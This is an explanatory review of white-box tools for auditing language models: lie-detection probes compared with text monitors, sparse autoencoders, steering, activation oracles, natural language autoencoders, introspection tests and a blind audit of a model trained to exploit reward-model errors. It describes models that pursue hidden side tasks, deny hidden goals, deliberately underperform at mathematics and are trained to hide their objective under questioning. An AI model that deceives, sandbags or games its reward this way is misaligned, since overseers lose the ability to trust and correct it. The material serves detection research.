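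Another 18% of the transcripts contain lies that models produced in deception games, under instruction or pressure, or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The remaining 6% cover special cases such as misreported tool results. An AI judge, Claude Fable 5, estimated that about 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

The follow-up question is also useful during a test. The researchers append "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation, write in the answer "Yes." themselves and score it with the probe, then do the same with "No.". The contrast score is the difference:

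contrast = s("Yes.") − s("No.")

The contrast should be high after a lie, when "Yes." is false, and low after an honest answer, when "No." is false. If something else in the conversation, such as its topic, raises both scores equally, subtracting one score from the other removes its effect.

### Four probe designs

The four probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained all use activations from the same six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. They differ in how many tokens they cover and how they combine the activations. The sizes and scores below are for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, and the scores come from FIBS transcripts kept out of training.

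| Probe | Tokens it reads | How it works | Trainable numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | The last one | Averages a linear probe at each layer | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLP ensemble | The last one | Averages a small neural network at each layer | 6,294,534 | 0.956 |
| EFC | The whole final exchange | Compresses the activations, then uses their average and how they vary together across tokens | 3,178,881 | 0.997 |
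| Axial | The whole final exchange | A small transformer that attends across tokens, then across layers | 7,347,969 | 0.998 |

The AUROC for the two ensembles is the mean of the six single-layer probes. EFC has about half as many trainable parameters as the MLP ensemble but performs better, which suggests that reading more of the exchange helps more than size alone.

### Probes against monitors that read text

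The largest comparison with text monitors used two collections of simulated workplaces, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. An AI agent had a user's task in every run, and in some runs its instructions also included a hidden side task. A text monitor, which is another language model, saw the agent's actions but not its instructions or chain of thought, and rated how suspicious each step was.

In SHADE-Arena the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best text monitor. In BashArena the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. These gaps are small, but they widened at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps. There, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspect steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large model. The probes also need far less computation, because they reuse activations that the agent already computes.

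Some details of the set-up qualify this result. The agent's activations reflect the instruction to pursue the side task, which the monitor was not shown. A probe that detected only this instruction would still do badly, since it would also flag the innocent steps before the side task began. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold using innocent steps from the test itself, but an auditor would not have labels showing which steps were innocent. In BashArena they chose a follow-up question specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions produced too many false alarms in long runs. Monitors from commercial providers did worse because the providers blocked some requests. When the researchers counted a refusal as maximum suspicion, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught more suspect steps than any probe in SHADE-Arena with Kimi K3 as the agent.

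The probes kept improving with more training data, with no sign of levelling off at 153,000 transcripts. All of them did far worse on the smallest audited model of each family. On most of the larger models, the four designs scored within 0.05 of each other, but on Kimi K3 the axial and EFC probes reached 0.98 and the linear ensemble only 0.89.

Other studies used tasks with answers the researchers could check. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines models that respond to dangerous requests with instructions that look harmful but are deliberately wrong. The researchers told a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Linear probes reliably separated these deliberate errors from correct answers, and the fake dangerous instructions resembled the deliberate errors.

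### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on contextual falsehoods can detect introspective ones. In the first test, they asked a model multiple-choice questions and kept those it answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a note saying that the answer key marked a different option. On one question about the Palaeolithic, the model had always chosen C, but after the note it argued for D and did not mention the key. They then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key, so the answer "Yes." was a lie.

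With a threshold set to flag 5% of honest text, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of such lies on all but the two smallest models and flagged at most 7% of honest replies. The linear and MLP ensembles caught at most 42% when the transcript did not include the model's reasoning.

The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position. A judge model from Anthropic rated each answer. On every model except the smallest, all four probes separated deceptive from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the researchers kept only answers that the judge considered maximally deceptive or fully truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of them. On some models, the truthful answers came from as few as two questions, so a probe might partly be detecting the topic rather than deception. A high AUROC again did not guarantee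 a usable threshold. On Kimi K3, the axial and EFC probes caught every deceptive answer without a false alarm, while the linear ensemble caught 17%.

The third test concerned hidden goals. On the pair of identical denials described earlier, the axial probe had an AUROC of 99.5%, with 94% recall and a 3% false positive rate.

The researchers repeated the test on eight planted-fault models, each with a different goal and its own probe. The table compares the axial probe with self-report, a simpler measure that uses only the probabilities of the model's next words. To calculate it, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, then subtracted the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No". A model may say "Yes" and still give "No" a higher probability than it would after an honest answer.

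| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Probe recall at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Avoids requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
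| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% |

The best result, 99.7%, is for Bird Labs. At the median, self-report did as well as the probe, with almost the same recall (39%). An auditor with grey-box access to these models would therefore have learned about as much from the output probabilities. On the political questions, by contrast, self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models, and the probes did better on the larger ones.

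Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the mathematics model does not always believe that it has a hidden goal. When they had it answer a mathematics question before asking about its goal, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Scores for all the other models also rose, but by at most about 0.12. This fits their explanation, but the conversation now also contained a wrong answer that contradicted the denial, which makes the task more like the contextual falsehoods in the training data. An auditor who did not know about the fault would not know which question to ask first.

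### Probes that fail on trained liars

Seven of these eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own conclusions were much less favourable. They began with lies on instruction. They gave 31 open models trivia questions that the models could answer, with one of 64 instructions that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. They tried four detectors:

- the Goldowsky-Dill probe;
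- a new probe that asks "did you lie?" and reads the activations at the answer;
- the unrelated-questions classifier, adapted to use the probabilities of "yes" and "no";
- a judge model that reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought.

All four did better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. They kept only transcripts whose chain of thought stated the relevant belief, to check that the models held it. They also tested some of the models on unrelated tasks. For instance, when they asked a model that secretly assumes the user is a woman to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender, it used feminine forms.

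Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained liars. It had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had already discarded every lie that the reasoning did not reveal. The judge also needs written reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without it, the judge scored 0.53 when the model was instructed to lie, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.84.

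To test whether training caused the probes' difficulties, the researchers instructed an ordinary model to assume the user's gender and deny doing so. The Goldowsky-Dill probe failed again, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe did well, which suggests that its earlier difficulties came from how training changes the model.

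*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, is a large collection of lies in six settings. It reported that probes and the unrelated-questions method performed near chance in many settings. The labels may explain some of that failure. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly in a harmless version but wrongly when the prompt makes the topic sound dangerous. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers that the benchmark treats as correct. The checking model disagreed with those answers in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest replies by Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues also found little evidence that earlier planted-fault models believed what they were supposedly lying about, so a detector that doesn't flag such "lies" may be correct.

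### Why the two studies disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with the earlier "did you lie?" probe on the seven shared behaviours. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the earlier probe. It was clearly better on six of the behaviours and slightly worse on the mathematics one. The transcripts included the chain of thought, which contains an explicit statement of the goal, so the 0.94 does not measure how well the probe works without it.

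The design of the probe explains much of the gap. When the researchers trained ordinary single-layer linear probes on FIBS, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The rest of the gap could come from the training data, the questions, the honest answers used for comparison or where the probe reads the activations, which they did not test separately. The earlier figure also averages over two versions of the base model, while theirs covers one.

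The studies' results differ less than they appear to, because Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC while Cooney and colleagues emphasise accuracy at a fixed threshold. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so it ranked many of the lies correctly even though its threshold, set on ordinary chat, was almost useless. The axial probe without the chain of thought had a median recall of 40% at a 2% false positive rate, which is a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, close to the 0.65 of the "did you lie?" probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the threshold for each model on that model's own honest denials. An auditor could get such denials only by asking about goals that the model almost certainly does not have.

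Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors may already be useful alongside other auditing tools, but they do not think detectors can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". The FIBS results do not change that. Suppose an auditor thinks a denial is equally likely to be honest or a lie. If a probe with 40% recall and a 2% false positive rate does not flag the denial, the probability that it is a lie falls only from 50% to 38%.

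### Artificial data and other models' words

FIBS consists almost entirely of simple tests and invented situations, and only 5.5% of its transcripts include a chain of thought. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed earlier reasoning from most of the transcripts before reading the activations. When they kept it in the SHADE-Arena runs of Nemotron-3 Nano, a small Nvidia model, every probe's AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60. On the largest Nemotron model, AUROC changed by less than 0.02. Keeping the reasoning helped in the answer-key test, perhaps because it often mentioned the key.

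Nearly all the text in FIBS also comes from people or from models other than the one being examined. In March 2026, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* still listed as an open question whether a detector could judge statements the model had not chosen to make. The FIBS probes, trained on such statements, detected lies that the models themselves told. This is encouraging for auditors, who can reuse one labelled dataset for many models.

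*AgentDecept* used one model's activations to judge another model's honesty. It passed records of Google's Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and applied its probes to GLM's activations. The probes' high AUROC shows that GLM's activations differ when it reads a false report. The score cannot show whether Gemini believed the report, because the test did not use Gemini's activations.

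## Experiments that translate internal states into features and sentences

Unlike probes, some tools can describe activations when nobody knows which fault to expect. Depending on the tool, the description is a set of concepts, a ranked list of words or a few paragraphs of English. An auditor who reads these descriptions may find a problem nobody had thought of. However, the descriptions are hard to verify because there is no known correct answer for what an activation contains.

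### Sparse autoencoders

A language model has far more concepts to represent than it has numbers at each position, so it spreads each concept across many numbers, and the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate them. Its encoder converts an activation h of, say, 4,096 numbers into a longer list c of perhaps 65,000, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from c:

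c = max(0, E h + b)

ĥ = D c + d

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and d. The max function replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty on the entries of c, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the network could rebuild h by mixing thousands of entries that mean nothing individually. The penalty pushes most entries to exactly 0, so each activation becomes a sum of a few columns of D. Each column is a feature, and the matching entry in c gives its strength. Researchers usually fix the length of the columns, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking c and enlarging D.

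The features come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the passages in which it is most active and asking a person or another language model what the passages have in common. The label is a guess from the strongest examples, and a feature labelled "deception" might respond mainly to spy novels.

An SAE can also lack a feature for the concept that matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a planted-fault model that exploits known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Their SAE, trained only on general text, had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connects them, which is that scoring systems have biases.

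SAEs have often given disappointing results on practical tasks. In March 2025 Nanda's team reported that linear probes on raw activations recognised harmful requests better than probes on SAE features, and gave SAE research a lower priority. The researchers had labelled data, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have. SAEs have done better in some searches for hidden information. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that an SAE method was the best of the earlier white-box tools on a model that secretly assumes the user's gender.

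### Steering

Steering tests whether a direction in the activations affects the model's answers. Researchers usually compute the direction from contrasting prompts. They run the model on text that involves the concept and on comparable text that does not, then subtract one average activation from the other:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

While the model processes a new text, they add the direction at a chosen layer, with a strength α:

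h′ = h + αv

For example, Anthropic's researchers obtained a direction for evaluation awareness by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matched prompt in which the model was told it was being tested.

Suppose a direction for "the user is a beginner" is active whenever a model gives short answers. The direction might cause the short answers, or the simple wording of the question might cause both. If researchers add the direction without changing the question and the answers get shorter, the direction can affect their length. Subtracting the direction during ordinary conversations tests whether the model depends on it in those conversations.

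Adding any large vector to a model's activations may change its output, so researchers compare the effect with that of a random vector. Even a vector with a clear meaning can have effects unrelated to that meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added vectors for ordinary nouns to the activations of Qwen3-235B, a large open model. At one layer and strength, the model then reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent trials, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

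A failure to steer is also hard to interpret, because a direction can carry information but have little influence where researchers add it. In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour.

### Words the model could say

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the model's final normalization and output matrix W to the hidden state h(l) of an intermediate layer l. The highest-scoring tokens in softmax(W × norm(h(l))) can show an answer forming several layers before the model gives it. The method needs no training, but it relies on the intermediate layer representing words in the same way as the final one. This is roughly true of late layers. In early layers, the top tokens are often unintelligible.

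Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a correction called the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change in h(l) would change the final layer's numbers, both at the same position and at later ones. They average this over positions and 1,000 prompts to obtain one matrix for each layer, J(l). The lens is then

softmax(W × norm(J(l) h(l)))

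The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) leaves the activation unchanged. Because of the averaging, the top words are those the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes such information as what a model does not output but could if asked.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

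The researchers also tested whether these directions affect what the model reports. Asked to think of a sport, Sonnet 4.5 had chosen soccer, but it answered "Rugby" after they swapped the soccer and rugby components of its activations. They then split the activation pattern for each of many concepts into two parts, one made from at most 16 of the lens's word directions and the other containing the rest. The first part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

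A model can thus report only a small part of what it computes, and other information can still shape its answers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the past tense and asked for the next word. The model's answer matched the tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked when the events took place. A bias could likewise affect a decision without its name appearing in the lens. The basic method also cannot show a concept whose name takes more than one token.

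### Activation oracles

A list of words does not show how the words are related. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained language models, which they call activation oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. Activation oracles are one kind of activation verbalizer, a language model that describes activations in words.

An oracle starts as a copy of the target model. The researchers run the target on a text and record its activations at some of the tokens. They then give the oracle a question preceded by one placeholder token for each recorded activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation v at its placeholder, rescaled to match the length of the list h already there:

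h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle writes an answer, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct answer more likely. The roughly one million training examples are of several types:

- questions about instructions that the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- requests to reproduce the tokens just before or after the recorded ones, which researchers can generate from any text without labels.

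Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on planted-fault models, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. Twenty of these models each help the user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On a model that secretly follows encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%. On two of the three types of secret they tried, the oracle did at least as well as the best black-box method, in which the model completes a user's message that begins with words such as "The secret is".

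An oracle may also succeed through text inversion, in which it uses the activations to reconstruct the target's input and then answers from that text as any language model could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests for this by training a separate model to reconstruct the text and passing only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. If the ordinary model answers equally well, the oracle may not be reporting anything beyond the input.

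In another test by Karvonen and colleagues, the prompt did not contain the answer. They trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, recorded the activations for a prompt with only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The oracle answered correctly about 14% of the time on open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. This shows that oracles can extract some information that is only in the weights, but most of these answers were wrong.

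Oracles are not trained to answer "I don't know". *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed for specifics. Some of the poor scores come from a badly placed threshold, which is also a problem for probes. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) examined a sycophancy test in which an oracle nearly always answered "No". Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83.

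Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on better questions. They had a language model split a target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half but might be answerable from the activations on that text. The new oracles gave less vague answers, though they still often made things up.

Asking the same question several times helps identify reliable answers. On the secret-word models, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the answers they kept were right, but only 19.4% of cases met the threshold. An auditor would thus get a correct answer that met the threshold in about 18 cases out of 100.

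### Natural language autoencoders

An auditor who asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian has suggested an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic removed the question. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both copies of the target model at the start. The verbalizer V receives a single activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

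‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to better reconstructions.

The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin by training both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. During later training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point.

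The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it recovers every activation perfectly. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so in long transcripts auditors have to choose which tokens to describe.

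### Why good reconstruction does not prove the text true

Suppose V and R reconstruct every activation perfectly and every description is true. Let S be the operation that swaps "rewarded" and "penalised" wherever they occur, so that applying it twice restores the text. Now make a second pair:

V′(h) = S(V(h)) and R′(text) = R(S(text))

The new verbalizer writes the reversed text, and the new reconstructor reverses it before reading it. Then

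R′(V′(h)) = R(S(S(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Both pairs reconstruct every activation equally well, but in the second pair every statement about reward is wrong. The reconstruction score cannot distinguish them.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point that reconstruction shows a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text may still describe the activation wrongly. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, obtained descriptions that identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

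A complete reversal is unlikely in practice, because both parts start as language models that already use words in their ordinary senses. But only this starting point and the penalty favour ordinary meaning. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers ended up producing garbled text while the reconstruction score rose.

Smaller errors are common even with these safeguards. One description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. Such a mistake may help reconstruction, because the name indicates the right subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing a true claim generally hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text hurt more than removing an unrelated false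 claim. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

### Checks on the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. They first tested whether the verbalizer passed hidden information to the reconstructor through its choice or order of words. If it did, rewriting the text should make reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the description, translating it into French or shuffling its points made reconstruction only slightly worse. The reconstructor thus seems to rely mainly on the meaning of the text, although this check could miss descriptions whose meaning was consistently reversed.

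They also tested whether the descriptions contained information known from the context, such as the user's occupation. Scores rose during training on five such tests, though on one only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so they do not show that the tool has found anything hidden.

Claims about the input are easy to check against the text. Another model rated many of them false, but claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Both patterns can help auditors, but they may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking, which nobody can check against the text.

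To test such a claim, the researchers edited descriptions and observed how the model behaved. They put the original and edited text through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering direction. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, which the researchers changed to a mouse, along with related words. When the steering was strong enough, the model most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. Only about half the attempts succeeded, and some produced odd sentences. The edit had introduced the word "mouse", so steering might simply have made the model more likely to say it.

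Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering the model accordingly produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. With the reversed pair V′ and R′, the same kind of edit would have pushed the model the other way, so this result supports the ordinary reading of the text. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

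They also checked whether the tool could detect evaluation awareness that the model does not mention. Nobody can observe what the model believes about being tested, so they changed conditions that should affect the belief. The tool's descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use. These mentions became more frequent when the researchers steered the model toward evaluation awareness and less frequent when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations. These results show that the measure changes in the expected direction, but they don't show that a reading of 20% means a 20% chance that the model thinks it is being tested. In one evaluation, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read the model's own words, apparently because the researchers had examined only 50 tokens from each long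 response.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's internal states reveal that a hint misled the model or that the model made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but further training could lower some of them.

The studies differ on whether the rate of false claims rises during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that it rises with the ordinary method in three families of open models. They limited the rise by training the verbalizer to describe the whole range of activations that could fit a text. With a single best guess, two descriptions can earn the same reward even if one fits a narrow range of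 activations and the other a wide one.

### Asking the model about itself

An auditor could also ask the model what is happening inside it. To test whether the answers depend on the model's internal states, researchers need to know what those states contain. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic therefore added known content to them himself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how he told a model that someone might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the steering direction for a concept in some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said that it did and named the concept. It reported the injection immediately, before it had written anything that could have revealed it. Lindsey warns that other details in such reports, such as the thought feeling "overly intense", may be made up.

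Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Among coherent answers, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections in its best layer. It named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, in a different layer. Llama 3.1 405B's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming the concept.

Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but the main test included only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With no false alarms in 30 trials, the true rate could be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also reports no false alarms across a variety of prompts. A steered model's "yes" is less reliable than these results suggest, since Qwen also agreed with some absurd claims. In many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.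 Lederman and Mahowald base their case on the layers where it clearly reported injections in itself more often.

Of Qwen's wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things with no apparent connection to the injected concept. Correct names came later in the answer than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped steering before the model began to reply, it detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in a middle or late layer. They conclude that the model can detect something unusual without identifying it, and that continued steering then makes the right word more likely.

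Other experiments suggest that some information about an injected concept's content is available to the model. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before questioning the model. The model's responses still carried information about which concept had been injected. The paper does not establish that noticing a concept and naming it share a mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in most trials when they used directions from the Jacobian lens. They had already written the beginning of the model's answer, which said that it had detected a thought, so the experiment measured only naming.

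Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has injected a concept, and Qwen detects injections at its best rate. If the false alarm rate is at most 9.5%, a "yes" raises the probability of an injection to at least 85%, while a "no" lowers it only to about 32%. The model's probabilities may contain more information than its reply. In trials where the models said no, Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens and found that the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. The last layers suppressed this difference.

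These figures apply to a sudden disturbance that researchers added from outside. A hidden goal is part of the model's weights, so there may be nothing unusual for the model to detect, and the model may also have learned to deny the goal. A denial is therefore weak evidence that the goal is absent. If the model reports a hidden goal, the auditor can use the report as a lead and test whether the model acts on that goal.

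## Blind audits of models with planted faults

In a blind audit, one group of researchers trains a fault into a model, and a second group that knows nothing about the fault tries to find it. Researchers call the first group the red team and the second group, the auditors, the blue team, terms borrowed from computer security. The auditors choose which tools to use and which leads to follow, then submit a report, which the red team grades. A tool that works well on labelled examples may not help in a blind audit, because the auditors have limited time and do not know what they are looking for.

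### A model that exploits its own scoring system

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a blind audit at Anthropic with four blue teams. The planted fault concerned reward models, which developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. A reward model, trained to imitate human ratings, scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot with information about those mistakes might learn to give answers that score well even when they are worse for users.

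The red team invented 52 such mistakes. The fictional reward models favoured recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish. They preferred a style of variable name that Python programmers avoid, and they marked down answers that recommended seeing a doctor. The red team then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three steps:

- It trained the model on invented documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, that described the mistakes as findings of an Oxford study.
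- It fine-tuned the model on answers that exploited 47 of the 52 mistakes.
- It used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that really made those 47 mistakes.

To test whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits, the red team had removed from its training data every example in which the other five mistakes could apply. After training, the model exploited those five as well, much more often than before. In another test, researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered mistake in reward models, such as favouring blocks of code, and then asked about a different article. The model adopted the new habit more often when the report attributed the preference to reward models than when it attributed a preference to, say, mathematicians. Models that had not been trained on the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour.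 Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

At first the model sometimes admitted this, so the red team made one of the 47 mistakes a severe penalty for answers that acknowledge flaws in training. They also added hostile questioning to the reinforcement learning.

### Four teams and their routes

The blue teams had up to three days. They began with an open investigation, after which the red team would ask them to explain why the model ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace this behaviour to the exploitation of reward models and name more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

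Three teams had the same access as a developer's own staff. They received the weights, about 70,000 fine-tuning examples, about 10,000 high-scoring examples from reinforcement learning, and a sample of 4.5 million text sequences from earlier training. One sequence in 10,000 came from the invented documents. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model. The times below show how long a team took to discover that the model knew about the fictional mistakes.

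| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Won |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | 11 | 31 | Won |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 | Won |
| 4 | Queries only | More than 14 | More than 70 | Lost |

One researcher in New York won for Team 1 before most of the team's Californian members were awake. The researcher ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the SAE features most active at the full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded most strongly to passages about biased reward models, which led directly to the invented documents. The organisers then split the team so that colleagues who had not seen the answer could continue as Team 2.

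Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its oddities. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and then looked at similar features. One of these led to 44 fine-tuning examples in which the red team had accidentally left tags marking a hidden scratchpad. Team 2 began the model's answers with such tags, a technique called prefilling, and its answers revealed more of its habits. Finally, the team ran the model on a list of these habits and found that the eighth most active feature concerned reward-model bias.

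Team 3 had the model's weights but only queried the model. It prefilled answers with a supposed private note about what the model should remember not to mention, and collected hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when its search for "Carlos Mendoza", a name from a reinforcement-learning example, succeeded. The name also appeared in an invented document because the model that wrote the documents kept reusing a few names. Auditors would be unlikely to have that shortcut in a real audit.

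Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause, though it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Marks and colleagues think the team had too many explanations to consider. For example, it could not rule out that training had taught each behaviour directly, whereas the other teams could check this in the training data.

### How much came from activations

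All three winning teams solved the game by finding the invented documents. Team 3 did so without examining any activations, while Team 4, which had access to neither activations nor data, failed. This suggests that access to the training data mattered most, although the teams also differed in size and experience. No team had activations without data, so the game did not test whether an auditor could win using internal states alone.

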